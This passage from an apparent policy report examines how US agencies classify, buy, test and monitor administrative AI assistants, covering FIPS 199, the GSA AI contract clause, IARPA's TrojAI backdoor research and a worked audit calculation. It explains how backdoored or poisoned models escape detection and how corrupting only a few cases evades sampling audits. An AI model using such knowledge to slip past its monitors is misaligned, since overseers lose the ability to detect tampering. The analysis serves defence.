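Rojas's critics should take seriously his point that an official who approves 300 drafts a day reviews them in name only. Pretending otherwise may be worse than admitting it, because everyone who later relies on the drafts assumes that somebody has read them. Phogat's argument is mainly about responsibility, but an agency can require a named person for every decision and still have nobody with time to check the drafts.

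But Rojas's conditions are network defences. Limited privileges would restrict what a hijacked agent could steal or break, and monitoring might show an assistant sending files to a strange server. Neither would reveal that a summary had left out the awkward replies, because slanted and fair summaries produce the same kind of traffic. It is also hard to confirm that the conditions are in place. The breach that shut down the Agriculture Department's farm-programme systems came less than four weeks after the conference, and nobody has said whether the buffer zone Rojas described covered those systems or whether AI agents were running there.

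Other agencies at the conference had made different trade-offs. Gray Barrett of the State Department estimated that StateChat saves each person about two hours a week, and said that new foreign service officers now get a training module on what the tools should not do. Officers and their managers decide whether to spend any of the saved time checking the chatbot's work. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency uses only particular models, with continuous monitoring, so that it can trust their output. Using only a few models makes it feasible to learn how they usually behave, as long as someone compares their answers in bulk.

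Carefully reading a sample of the output takes less work than glancing at all of it, and would be more likely to reveal a tilt in a ranking or a run of similar omissions. A person has to check the sample against the original documents. Under the arrangement Rojas described, officials would instead rely on the tool's own report of what it had done, and a slanted model would also generate that report.

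## How governments decide which systems are critical

An AI tool's official label partly determines how closely an agency guards and checks it. American officials have at least five such labels. Different bodies devised them for different purposes, so a chatbot can rank high under one and not be covered by another.

### Five American labels

Officials must give every ordinary federal computer system a security rating. They use *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They estimate how much harm would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and rate each of the three as low, moderate or high. Low means the agency could still perform its main functions, though noticeably less well. Moderate means significant damage, such as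 a significant financial loss or harm to people that does not threaten their lives. High means the agency could not perform at least one of its main functions, or people might die. The standard excludes only classified information and national security systems, so it covers almost all administrative AI.

In 2015, after the theft of the OPM personnel files, the government also began listing its High Value Assets, the systems that need more protection than the rest. Under a December 2018 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), an agency can list a system if its information is of high value to the government or its adversaries, if the agency could not carry out its essential functions on time without the system, or if the system helps keep the whole civilian government secure. This is the only label that agencies can give a system solely because it is valuable to an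 adversary. Agencies do not publish their lists, so outsiders cannot tell whether any chatbot is on one. The category was still in use when NIST (2025) asked for comments on draft requirements for protecting critical systems and high value assets.

In response to the SolarWinds compromise, President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 directed NIST to define "critical software". NIST's definition depends on what a program can do, for example whether it runs with elevated privileges or controls access to data. Network monitoring tools like SolarWinds' Orion qualify. But NIST recommended starting with software that agencies run on their own machines and leaving cloud software until later. A hosted AI assistant therefore fell outside the first phase, although the web browser an official uses to reach it was included.

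CISA's list of National Critical Functions, published in 2019, covers the whole country. CISA's *National Critical Functions* defines them as functions of government and business whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. There are 55, in four groups:

- Connect (9), such as internet routing and satellite access.
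- Distribute (9), such as electricity and cargo.
- Manage (24), such as elections and hazardous materials.
- Supply (13), such as water and housing.

Being on the list places no legal duty on anyone.

The newest label, "high-impact AI", comes from M-25-21, a memo OMB issued in April 2025. A tool is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. It can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train the staff who operate it, and give the people it affects a way to appeal. They must stop using a tool that doesn't meet these requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are small, short pilots.

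| Label | What officials have to judge | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 rating | How much harm would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability | In force |
| High Value Asset | Whether a system is valuable to the government or its adversaries, or essential to the government's work | In use, with unpublished lists |
| Critical software | Whether a program has access that would make tampering dangerous | President Trump's June 2025 cybersecurity order left the 2021 order in place |
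| National Critical Function | Whether losing or corrupting an activity would seriously harm the country | CISA still publishes the list, but the administration wants to move much of the work to the states |
| High-impact AI | Whether a tool's output is a principal basis for decisions about rights or safety | In force since April 2025 |

### Rating a letter-drafting assistant

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant to draft replies to people who write in about late payments. FIPS 199 applies to information, so officials start by listing the kinds of information the assistant handles. NIST's 2008 guide to the standard helps them rate each kind. Reasonable ratings would look like this.

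| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' letters and case details | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Published benefit rules that the assistant searches | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Templates and routine office messages | Low | Low | Low |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

The letters contain names, addresses and details of people's finances, and NIST's guide says that confidentiality for personal information should generally be rated moderate. Integrity is rated moderate because a wrong deadline could cost a claimant weeks of income. The guide says altered information usually does the most damage when somebody acts on it or passes it to the public, and this office does both. Availability is rated low because caseworkers could write the letters themselves for a few days.

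The whole system takes the highest rating in each column, and its overall rating is the highest of those three. The assistant is therefore a moderate-impact system.

One unusual kind of record can raise the rating of a whole system. If the office also wrote to people hiding from violent partners, disclosing an address could get someone killed. The system would then be rated high for confidentiality, and therefore high overall, even if only a dozen of its letters went to such people.

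Under the guide, officials have to estimate the harm without counting what the agency does to limit it, so a manager can't justify a low integrity rating on the grounds that a caseworker reads every draft. That seems wise for an AI tool, because reviewers can miss its mistakes.

Nobody rates the model itself. NIST acknowledged in the 2004 standard that programs need protection too, but "in the interest of simplification" it assumed the ratings for information would cover the worst case. This works well enough for a single office, because a corrupted model would do most of its damage through the letters.

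### Forty agencies and one assistant

Suppose 40 agencies use the same assistant on a shared platform, and each rates its own use as moderate. FIPS 199 combines ratings by taking the highest, and NIST's guide likewise gives shared infrastructure the highest rating among the systems it supports. By this method alone, the platform is rated moderate, the same as if only one agency used it.

The harm adds up across agencies. Suppose 40 agencies each send 5,000 letters a month using the same model, and somebody has tampered with it so that one letter in 100 gives the wrong deadline. Each agency sends 50 bad letters a month, which could easily pass for clerical error, but together they send 2,000. Each agency has rated its own system correctly, and none can see the total.

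The guide gives officials grounds for a higher rating by warning that information with little or no sensitivity by itself may be highly sensitive in bulk, a problem also known as the mosaic effect. In 2008, the guide observed that tools for piecing such information together were improving rapidly. Officials can also raise a system's rating because other systems depend on it, or because of "the sheer number" of systems that do.

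| | One agency | Forty agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Moderate, because the letters identify people | Arguably high, because one store shows which citizens are in difficulty across 40 programmes |
| Integrity | Moderate, because a wrong deadline could cost someone money | Arguably high, because the same error reaches people everywhere and could go unnoticed |
| Availability | Low, because staff can write the letters | Moderate, because 40 backlogs would build up at once |

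The guide gives the most support for the change in the integrity rating, stating that undetected loss of integrity "can be catastrophic for many information types". The change in the availability rating depends on what has happened to the staff. An agency that bought the assistant and then cut the team that used to write its letters could no longer justify rating availability as low. The guide suggests that officials review a low availability rating if the agency's own planning requires the system to be back within three hours.

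All of these increases are optional. The guide says that ratings "may need to be adjusted" and mostly leaves the decision to the system's owner. For a platform like USAi, the obvious owner is GSA, which could rate the platform higher than any single agency's use would justify. If the 40 agencies had each bought the assistant directly from the supplier, there would be 40 owners, each considering only its own 5,000 letters. FIPS 199 can therefore account for shared dependence only if someone is responsible for assessing all the users together.

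The high rating can apply to office tools as well as power stations. The State Department, for example, cleared StateChat, a chatbot for office work, at that level.

NIST's working draft of an updated guide, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), proposes better treatment of privacy and a new catalogue of information types. The existing guidance stays in force until NIST finishes the update. In April 2026, NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026) announced an online version of the older catalogue, so agencies are evidently still using it.

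### Harm to the public and value to a spy

Agencies labelled 445 AI uses high-impact in the 2025 inventory, 12.3 per cent of the total, according to Brookings. Veterans Affairs accounted for more than 200 of them, ExecutiveGov reported, which makes sense for a department that runs hospitals.

A model that screens applications for housing assistance clearly deserves to be called critical, since a bad answer could leave a family homeless, but few foreign intelligence services would have much use for it. They would much rather have access to an assistant that summarises a trade negotiator's email, which would normally not be classed as critical because nobody's benefits or safety depend on the summary.

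The AI governance company FairNow points out that M-25-21's definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and strategic assets, so some tools of interest to a foreign state will qualify. But officials still have to ask which decisions depend on a tool's output, so an assistant that reads thousands of sensitive files can fall outside the definition if no decisions depend on what it produces.

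The Biden administration's rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, and agencies reported 351 such uses in 2024, or 16.5 per cent of that year's inventory. The rules changed in 2025 and now require the output to be a principal basis for the decision. Federation of American Scientists analysts describe the new memo as more flexible and more agency-driven than the old one. Brookings could match only some of the uses across the two years. Of the matched uses that the old rules had covered, 175 were rated high-impact under the new rules and 32 were not, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses were rated high-impact for the first time.

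The downgraded uses included machine learning to sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. That may be accurate, but a foreign service could interfere with the FBI without controlling its decisions, by influencing which threats agents looked at first.

Even tools that keep the high-impact label may not get all the safeguards that come with it. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards, partly because the inventory covers 2025 and OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to document their compliance.

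OMB's memo M-25-21 is about public trust, so its high-impact label is a poor guide to espionage targets. The memo leaves the ordinary security approval process in place, and a tool without the label still needs a FIPS 199 rating. The lack of a label on the other 87.7 per cent of the inventory does not mean that an attacker would ignore those tools.

The High Value Asset test comes closer to what a spy would look for. But agencies nominate their own systems, and they may not realise that a new chatbot's logs have become worth stealing, much as few people once saw OPM's files as a target.

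### The critical-functions list and its critics

CISA created its list of functions partly because an older list had missed weaknesses shared by many systems. The older list, kept by the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, catalogued individual facilities and systems whose loss would be catastrophic, and had 1,404 entries by May 2021. CISA officials told government auditors that the failure of one large electrical transformer might fall below the programme's threshold, but that an attacker who could exploit the same flaw in many transformers at once could cause regional or national effects. Office assistants that rely on the same model pose the same problem, since none would qualify for the list by itself.

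CISA (2021) argued that officials had to look beyond individual assets and organisations to functions and services. Its analysts break each function into smaller ones, then into the systems and assets that support them. "Supply water", for example, leads to public water systems and then to treatment plants. By October 2021 they had divided all 55 functions into subfunctions. They had also used the framework to identify which other activities would be affected when a cyberattack shut the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the southeastern United States.

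This approach suits administrative AI in principle. "Operate Government" is one of the 55 functions, and CISA's definition includes corruption as well as disruption, so a model that gave wrong answers without anyone noticing would count. But almost everything a government does falls under that function, so the label is useful only if somebody identifies the particular platforms and suppliers that many offices share.

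GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that few people outside CISA's headquarters were using the framework. Of the 25 officials and industry representatives GAO interviewed, seven knew of CISA's new direction and supported it, but most were not involved in the framework, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals. Five of the six CISA regional cybersecurity advisers GAO spoke to were not using it or did not see how it would affect the organisations they advised. State officials complained of complicated academic presentations that they did not know how to use. GAO also found no documented plan setting out what the framework should achieve and how.

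CISA replied that people with local responsibilities were the least likely to know the framework, because its purpose was to analyse risks that cross industries or affect the whole country. That is a reasonable defence of the design, since a water company can fix its pumps without a theory of national dependence. But CISA also conceded that it had to connect the framework better with local work. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to involve outsiders in developing the framework and another to write down its goals.

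GAO's sample was small and covered only four industries (energy, water, manufacturing and information technology), so it gives a rough picture at best. GAO also did not examine government offices as users of technology. But CISA's own regional staff did not understand the framework in 2022, so it was unlikely to be guiding decisions about chatbots then.

### What has changed since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of federal policy on critical infrastructure, including the government's various lists of functions. The administration has since proposed more localised risk management and wants to hand core responsibilities for infrastructure security to the states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (March 2026). The report predicts that, if Congress agrees, varied local arrangements would replace a national system.

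Moving the work closer to the people who run the infrastructure addresses part of GAO's complaint. CISA had said that nearly 40 per cent of the 55 functions were local, and state officials will know their own water systems better than federal officials do. This approach works poorly for shared AI suppliers. If offices in 30 states and a dozen federal agencies depend on one model, officials in each state see only their own contract, and the shared dependence can be seen only when someone looks at the contracts together.

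CISA has also been shrinking. In September 2026, Alger's *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* linked its withdrawal of several services to budget cuts and a declining workforce. According to *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, the agency said it wanted to reduce redundancy and would direct organisations to its published security goals. One of the six assessments measured how well an organisation managed its dependence on outside technology suppliers, a subject that FIPS 199 ratings tend to miss. CISA carried out that assessment only 63 times in the 2020 fiscal year.

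The government also has a new framework, ANCHOR, for discussing infrastructure risks with companies. It lacks the liability protections of the framework it replaced, Smart Cities Dive reported. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of a group through which healthcare organisations share security information, said industry leaders had relied on those protections to speak candidly about sensitive weaknesses. Officials would need at least as much candour from an AI company to learn how many agencies a single fault could affect.

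### How the European Union does it

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, sets its scope by organisation. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, health, cloud computing and public administration, and in most of them it applies to every organisation above a certain size. Central government bodies count as "essential entities" whatever their size. Regional bodies are covered if disruption to their services could have a significant impact, and each country decides whether to include local councils. The directive excludes national security, defence and law enforcement bodies.

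A European ministry covered by NIS2 therefore has to manage the risks to all the systems it uses for its work, including a letter-drafting assistant, without first deciding whether the assistant is critical. The directive also requires it to manage the security of its supply chain. If a serious incident occurs, the ministry must send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours.

NIS2 also offers an answer to the 40-agency problem. EU countries, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency can jointly assess the risks of a critical supply chain that many organisations share. They can consider political risks, such as a supplier's exposure to a foreign government, as well as technical ones. This allows them to examine the risks of a common AI supplier across all the organisations that use it. The directive does not list AI developers as a category, though some probably qualify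 as cloud providers.

EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully done so. NIS2 covers whole organisations, so it gives a ministry little help in deciding which of its hundreds of systems to protect first.

### When everything is critical

The usual objection to widening any of these labels is that if letter-drafting assistants count as critical, so does nearly every other piece of office software, and the label is no longer useful for setting priorities. Staff in one CISA region told GAO that this had already happened with the 55 functions. Because the functions were unranked, staff said, everything was "equally critical" and they had no clear sense of what to do first. In 2019 CISA had planned to build a tiered register ranking the functions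 by priority, but that plan had evidently not reached the region.

The consequences of a label also affect how freely officials apply it. Under the older infrastructure programme, a state with more listed sites could look riskier in the formula for federal security grants. CISA officials said that states often nominated borderline sites. Between the 2018 fiscal year and May 2021, states nominated 421 sites, CISA turned down most of them, and the list grew by only 38. The high-impact AI label brings paperwork instead of money, so agencies have a reason to keep tools off the list. Nobody has shown that this incentive explains the 32 downgrades.

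Labelling too many systems as critical can also weaken security. High ratings are expensive to meet, and an agency that had to protect every drafting tool like a payments system might not provide any. Its staff might then go back to unofficial tools.

The objection is strong against calling each assistant critical, but much less so against giving a higher rating to the few platforms and models that many assistants share. Forty offices could keep their own ratings at moderate while one team rated the common platform as high and paid for the extra protection once. Such ranking is possible, since the old infrastructure programme put only 88 of its 1,404 entries in the top tier. Somebody would still have to know which offices share a platform or model, and OMB no longer requires individual inventory entries for the ordinary commercial assistants that are most likely to have a supplier in common.

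## Safeguards in procurement, testing and monitoring

Few ordinary AI office assistants are labelled critical, but agencies do sign contracts for them. Since 19 October 2026, new AI contracts made through GSA have had to include a clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on how suppliers handle government data and change their models. The clause gives an agency rights against its supplier, but it does not bind thieves or saboteurs, so agencies also need records of where data came from, tight permissions, tests of models and checks on finished work.

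### How the GSA clause took shape

GSA circulated a first version of its AI contract clause in January 2026, a fuller draft in March and a revised proposal in June, and received more than 75 comments over the summer. At the end of September it issued the final text as a "class deviation", a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts, so agencies with older contracts may not have its protection.

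| | March draft | June proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI | All AI systems | Language models, except those built into common products or incidental to the purchase | Language models, chatbots, agents and office tools in which the model is a material feature |
| Foreign AI | Banned, components included | Contractors to favour American-run models, with incidental foreign components allowed | Limits on origin and foreign control, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
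| Suppliers behind the contractor | Contractor answers for them | "Due diligence", and separate terms for four kinds of supplier | "Best efforts" at due diligence, and terms for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Political slant | No partisan judgements in the system's output | No partisan judgements introduced through training data, fine-tuning, retrieval or system prompts | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

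The change of scope matters most for administrative AI. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, gave a word processor as an example of what the June proposal exempted, so the proposal probably would not have covered Copilot in an official's word processor. The final text covers document and productivity tools by name, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause does not cover a contractor's own internal use of AI if the government neither needs the tool nor has access to it.

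### Government data and government usage context

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government ownership of prompts, uploaded files, system prompts, answers and logs, and barred suppliers from using any of it to train models or guide their business decisions. The June proposal also barred them from selling the data or passing it to anyone outside the contract. Suppliers must delete what they hold when a contract ends. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) points out that the final clause lists "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" among the things to delete. Embeddings belong on that list because researchers have recovered the original text from them.

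The June proposal also called for "eyes off" controls, which automatically block a supplier's staff from reading government data. These would have protected data on government clouds from foreign engineers better than Microsoft's digital escorts did. The final text is looser, letting hosting, support and security companies reach the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. Some access is probably right, because a support team that could read nothing would struggle to find out how a stranger's email had hijacked an assistant.

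The most original part of the clause concerns records that contain no government text. The March draft left technical data such as token counts and processing times unprotected unless they revealed "government usage context", a phrase it did not define. At a public listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, proposed three questions to settle what deserves protection:

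1. Is the record tied to the government's use of the tool?
2. Does it reveal how the government operates?
3. Can somebody draw that conclusion from the records together, even if no single record reveals it?

*‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the final definition uses nearly the same criteria. It covers records, alone or in aggregate, that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works or support "a material inference" about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

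Suppose a supplier's usage figures show that one embassy's requests tripled on the weekend before a trade negotiation. The figures contain nothing anyone typed, but they reveal a workload and perhaps a priority. Because of its third question, the definition would also cover the earlier example of scattered questions about leases and travel to Eastvale. That third question in practice writes the mosaic effect into a contract.

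A supplier still has to decide what counts as a material inference, and it may not know enough about the embassy's calendar to judge. The definition also doesn't reduce the amount of data stored, so a thief who copied the supplier's logs would get the same records whether or not the contract protected them. An agency that wants less exposure also has to shorten how long the logs are kept.

### What happened to the limits on foreign AI

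The March draft banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, that could have ruled out an American product because a programmer in Toronto had contributed to one of its open-source parts.

The June proposal replaced the ban with criteria. As much as possible, contractors were to use models run by American companies that operated under American law and that no foreign government could compel to hand over government data. Companies under an adversary government's direction could not develop or operate the core model, the data storage or the part that generates answers. Suppliers had to give 30 days' notice before changing a model to comply with another country's law. That notice would have helped against a rule like China's on socialist values, if the supplier knew about the change and disclosed it.

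GSA also asked commenters whether the clause dealt with foreign control that could covertly affect outputs or decisions "without changing the contracting entity", according to Alston Privacy. The question matters because an American company can remain the contractor while an overseas investor, subcontractor or employee gains influence over the model.

The final text still limits origin, ownership and foreign control. Prime contractors do not have to pass those limits on to the developers of fully open models, who publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. The exception does not cover open-weight models, including DeepSeek's best-known ones, whose developers publish only the parameters.

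It is a sensible place to draw the line, because outsiders can at least check published training data for tampering. They may still miss it. The attacker in the XZ case hid an implant among public test files, and the few hundred documents that planted a backdoor in laboratory models would be very hard to spot among billions.

### The objections

Contractors mostly complained about being held responsible for models they do not run. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a coalition of government suppliers as saying that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". A reseller cannot guarantee that another company's model is neutral, or stop the developer's staff from reading prompts. Palantir called the idea irrational and asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule, partly because, it argued, the agency lacked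 the authority to make a government-wide rule.

Trade groups objected less to screening for foreign control than to GSA's first wording of it. The Professional Services Council welcomed the move to risk-based screening but thought the terms unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC, 2026). ACT, which represents app developers, wanted obligations to depend on the amount and sensitivity of the data a model would process (ACT, 2026).

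Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely accepted this by limiting the passed-on terms to subcontractors that handle government data. This works well against espionage, because a company that never holds an agency's files cannot leak them. But it works badly against sabotage, because a developer can plant a backdoor in a model and publish the parameters without ever handling government data. The limits on foreign control cover part of that gap, but only for developers that have been identified as foreign-controlled.

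Civil-liberties groups feared instead that officials could use the clause's "unbiased AI principles", which come from a 2025 executive order against "woke" AI, to punish suppliers whose models gave answers the administration disliked. GSA removed most of that language but kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that the reduced version would do much less harm but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor.

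The deleted language happened to list the places where a foreign state might introduce a slant, from training data to system prompts. Its removal probably does little harm, because it prohibited only a contractor's intentional acts. A contractor whose model had been poisoned by an outsider would not have violated it.

### Notice of changes and the right to test

Under the final clause, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use a new model alongside the old one before the switch, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. It must also report any change that materially weakens the model's accuracy or safeguards within seven days of identifying it, so it has no duty to report a change it hasn't noticed. If another company controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to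 get access to the successor.

Zava advises buyers to have their own test cases ready, since a month of access is of little use to an office with no tests to run. Even with plenty of notice, the timing can be difficult. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' warning that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November 2026. OpenAI had scheduled its model-testing tools to shut down the same day, so an office using them to compare that version with its replacement would have had to rebuild its tests in the same two months.

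The government may also run automated tests on the system as its staff use it. Under the March draft it could keep the test questions secret from the supplier, which is wise because a supplier that knew them could train a model to pass. An agency that asked the same questions every week would have a fair chance of noticing a broad change in behaviour, but would be much less likely to find a backdoor or a narrow slant.

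The government can suspend the model at any time. After a termination for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing it, up to 25 per cent of the affected order. This liability is a limited deterrent for suppliers and does not deter intruders.

### Provenance and permissions

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, a guide for organisations that train or run AI. It covers the risks from untrustworthy supplier data, deliberately altered data, and drift, where the data an AI system handles gradually becomes less like the data it was trained on. The agencies recommend recording where each dataset came from, keeping that record in a form that nobody can change undetected, and computing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.

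A benefits agency preparing old letters for fine-tuning could compute a hash of each letter when it collected them and check the hashes just before training. If an intruder edited 50 letters in between, the check would reveal the changes. It would not reveal letters that were already wrong when the agency collected them, whether because of a dishonest caseworker or an out-of-date rule, since a hash shows only whether the text has changed.

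The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre led a second guide, on AI supply chains, in October 2025, and more allied agencies later endorsed it. It treats data, models, software, hardware and outside services as separate sources of risk, and encourages buyers to find out what their systems contain. A record of those contents would have helped after the LiteLLM attack, when organisations had to work out whether they used the component. Neither guide is binding, and an agency that rents a hosted assistant must rely on the supplier to do most of what the guides recommend.

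Digital signatures extend the same idea to finished models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a free tool for signing model files in April 2025. As with SolarWinds' updates, a signature protects a model only from changes made after signing.

Narrow permissions are probably the most useful of these measures because they limit the damage whatever the cause. An assistant that can read only one mailbox and cannot send anything outside the office is of little use to a spy, whether he has stolen its access token, hidden instructions in an email or planted a backdoor in the model. Narrow permissions do not help against slanted summaries, because an assistant needs no special access to leave something out.

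American standards bodies have started to adapt their general rules to AI. In August 2025 NIST proposed sets of security controls for particular uses, including office assistants, fine-tuned models and agents. That December it published a preliminary draft applying its cybersecurity framework to AI. Also in August 2025, FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services once so that many agencies can rely on the result, began prioritising chatbots for routine federal work. Its reviewers look at how a company protects its service through encryption, access controls and monitoring, so they would be unlikely to find something harmful that a model had learned before it reached the service.

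### What TrojAI found

The most sustained public attempt to inspect models for hidden behaviour is TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. It started in 2020 with detecting backdoors and expanded in 2022 to removing them. Its teams concentrated on finished models, because organisations that get a model from elsewhere usually cannot see how it was trained. NIST and other laboratories ran the tests, and a public leaderboard let outside researchers compete.

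*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), identifies two methods of detecting backdoors. The first, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and needs little computing power, and it worked best on smaller models when the testers had reference models for comparison. In large and complex models, the trace of a backdoor becomes too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

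The second method, trigger inversion, searches for an input that would cause the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially in the later rounds, as the models grew.

Neither method works well on the large language models that agencies now buy. Reese and colleagues call these models "a security crisis" and say traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for them. An image classifier accepts a fixed grid of pixels, whereas a language model accepts almost any text, and the cue may be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase. The programme could not start on large language models until Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, so its results come from older and smaller models than today's leading ones.

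Three of its other findings bear on government offices:

- Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and moving a detector from one kind of AI to another took significant work. An agency cannot assume that a scanner which did well in one setting will do well on its own assistant.
- Models develop "natural Trojans" without any attacker, by learning accidental shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. A scanner may therefore raise an alarm about an innocent flaw. The weaker code that DeepSeek's R1 wrote when a request mentioned Tibet might be a flaw of this sort.
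- Nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. The teams reduced the threat without eliminating it, so an agency that found a backdoor would do better to switch models than to repair the one it had.

Access is another obstacle. Weight analysis requires the model's parameters, and trigger inversion generally works better with them. Agencies that use hosted assistants do not have the parameters, and the June version of GSA's clause expressly let contractors keep them secret. In practice, the supplier would have to run the scan or give a government team the access to run it.

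Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated "AI Red Team", which attacks the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, or rely on a certification body. They also recommend combining several defences, including filters and continuous monitoring while a model is in use. If nobody can certify a model as clean in advance, organisations have to rely more on monitoring its behaviour.

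### What logs can catch

An agency can monitor an assistant by logging its behaviour or by checking its work. The final GSA clause requires a summary of the steps a system took, the documents it retrieved and any human access to the data, as far as the system records them. An official investigating an odd answer could use this to see that the assistant had relied on an email from a stranger. The clause states that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

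Logs work best against theft and hijacking, which leave behind events such as a login from a new place or a file sent to an unfamiliar server. Somebody has to read them quickly, though, because the contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and a thief could use stolen access tokens for all of that time. A slanted or subtly unreliable model produces logs that look normal.

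### A worked audit

Catching corrupted answers requires rechecking finished cases. Suppose a benefits office knows that 5 per cent of its decisions contain a mistake, and an auditor wants to check whether the rate has risen to 6 per cent since the supplier changed the model. She has experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again.

She has to choose two risks. If the rate is still 5 per cent, she accepts a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If it has risen to 6 per cent, she wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing. Because she cares only about an increase, she uses a one-sided test. Standard statistical tables translate these choices into the multipliers 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of cases, n, is

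n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) ÷ (0.06 − 0.05)]²

The two terms in the numerator are about 0.3585 and 0.1999. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 55.84, and squaring that result gives about 3,118 cases.

In a sample that size, she would expect 156 mistakes at the old rate and 187 at the new one. She raises the alarm at 176 or more. If each recheck takes ten minutes, the audit takes 520 hours, or about 14 weeks for one person working full-time. The GSA clause allows 30 days for evaluating a new model. Four people could just about finish the audit in that time if they ran past cases through the new model and did nothing else.

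The size of the sample depends mainly on the size of the change she wants to detect.

| Error rate, up from 5 per cent | Cases to recheck |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 150 |
| 7 per cent | 820 |
| 6 per cent | 3,100 |
| 5.5 per cent | 12,100 |
| 5.1 per cent | 296,000 |

Halving the increase in the error rate roughly quadruples the number of cases an auditor must recheck to detect it. A modest audit therefore readily catches a model that has gone badly wrong, and an attacker's best way to avoid detection is to corrupt only a few cases. If the office handles 50,000 cases a month and an attacker corrupts 50 of them, the error rate rises from 5 to 5.1 per cent. The auditor would have to recheck almost six months of cases to detect that. Her sample of 3,118 would contain about three of the corrupted cases, which would look like ordinary mistakes.

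The calculation also makes her task look easier than it is, because it assumes that she knows the old rate exactly. If she had to estimate that rate from a sample, she would need about 6,400 cases from before the change and 6,400 from after it. If the tampering began before she measured the baseline, the baseline already includes its effects.

An attacker can also do harm without changing the overall error rate. Suppose half the office's errors are wrongful refusals and half are wrongful payments. A tampered model could make more wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful payments, keeping the rate at 5 per cent while wrongly refusing hundreds more people. The auditor would find this only by counting the two kinds of error separately, or by comparing regions or groups of claimants, and each comparison needs its own large sample.

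Even flawless rechecks of decisions would miss some tampering. If an intruder has edited the case files, a careful reviewer who works from them will agree with the model's wrong answer. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may go along with it, as many people do in experiments. Reviewers should therefore start from the original documents, before they see the model's answer. Rechecks also won't detect data theft, which changes no decisions and so doesn't affect the error rate.

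If the office repeats the audit every month and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46 per cent. The office also could not determine the cause of a real alarm from the audit alone, because a poisoned model, a careless update and a new kind of claim can all raise the rate by a point.

The office could spend fewer hours by taking larger samples where mistakes do most harm or a foreign state would have most to gain, and smaller samples elsewhere. It could also run a fixed set of old cases through the assistant every week, which takes almost no work once experts have settled the right answers. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so each case needs several tries. The weekly test would reveal a sudden general change well before the audit did, but it would miss a change confined to kinds of case not in the set.

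### Proposals for government action

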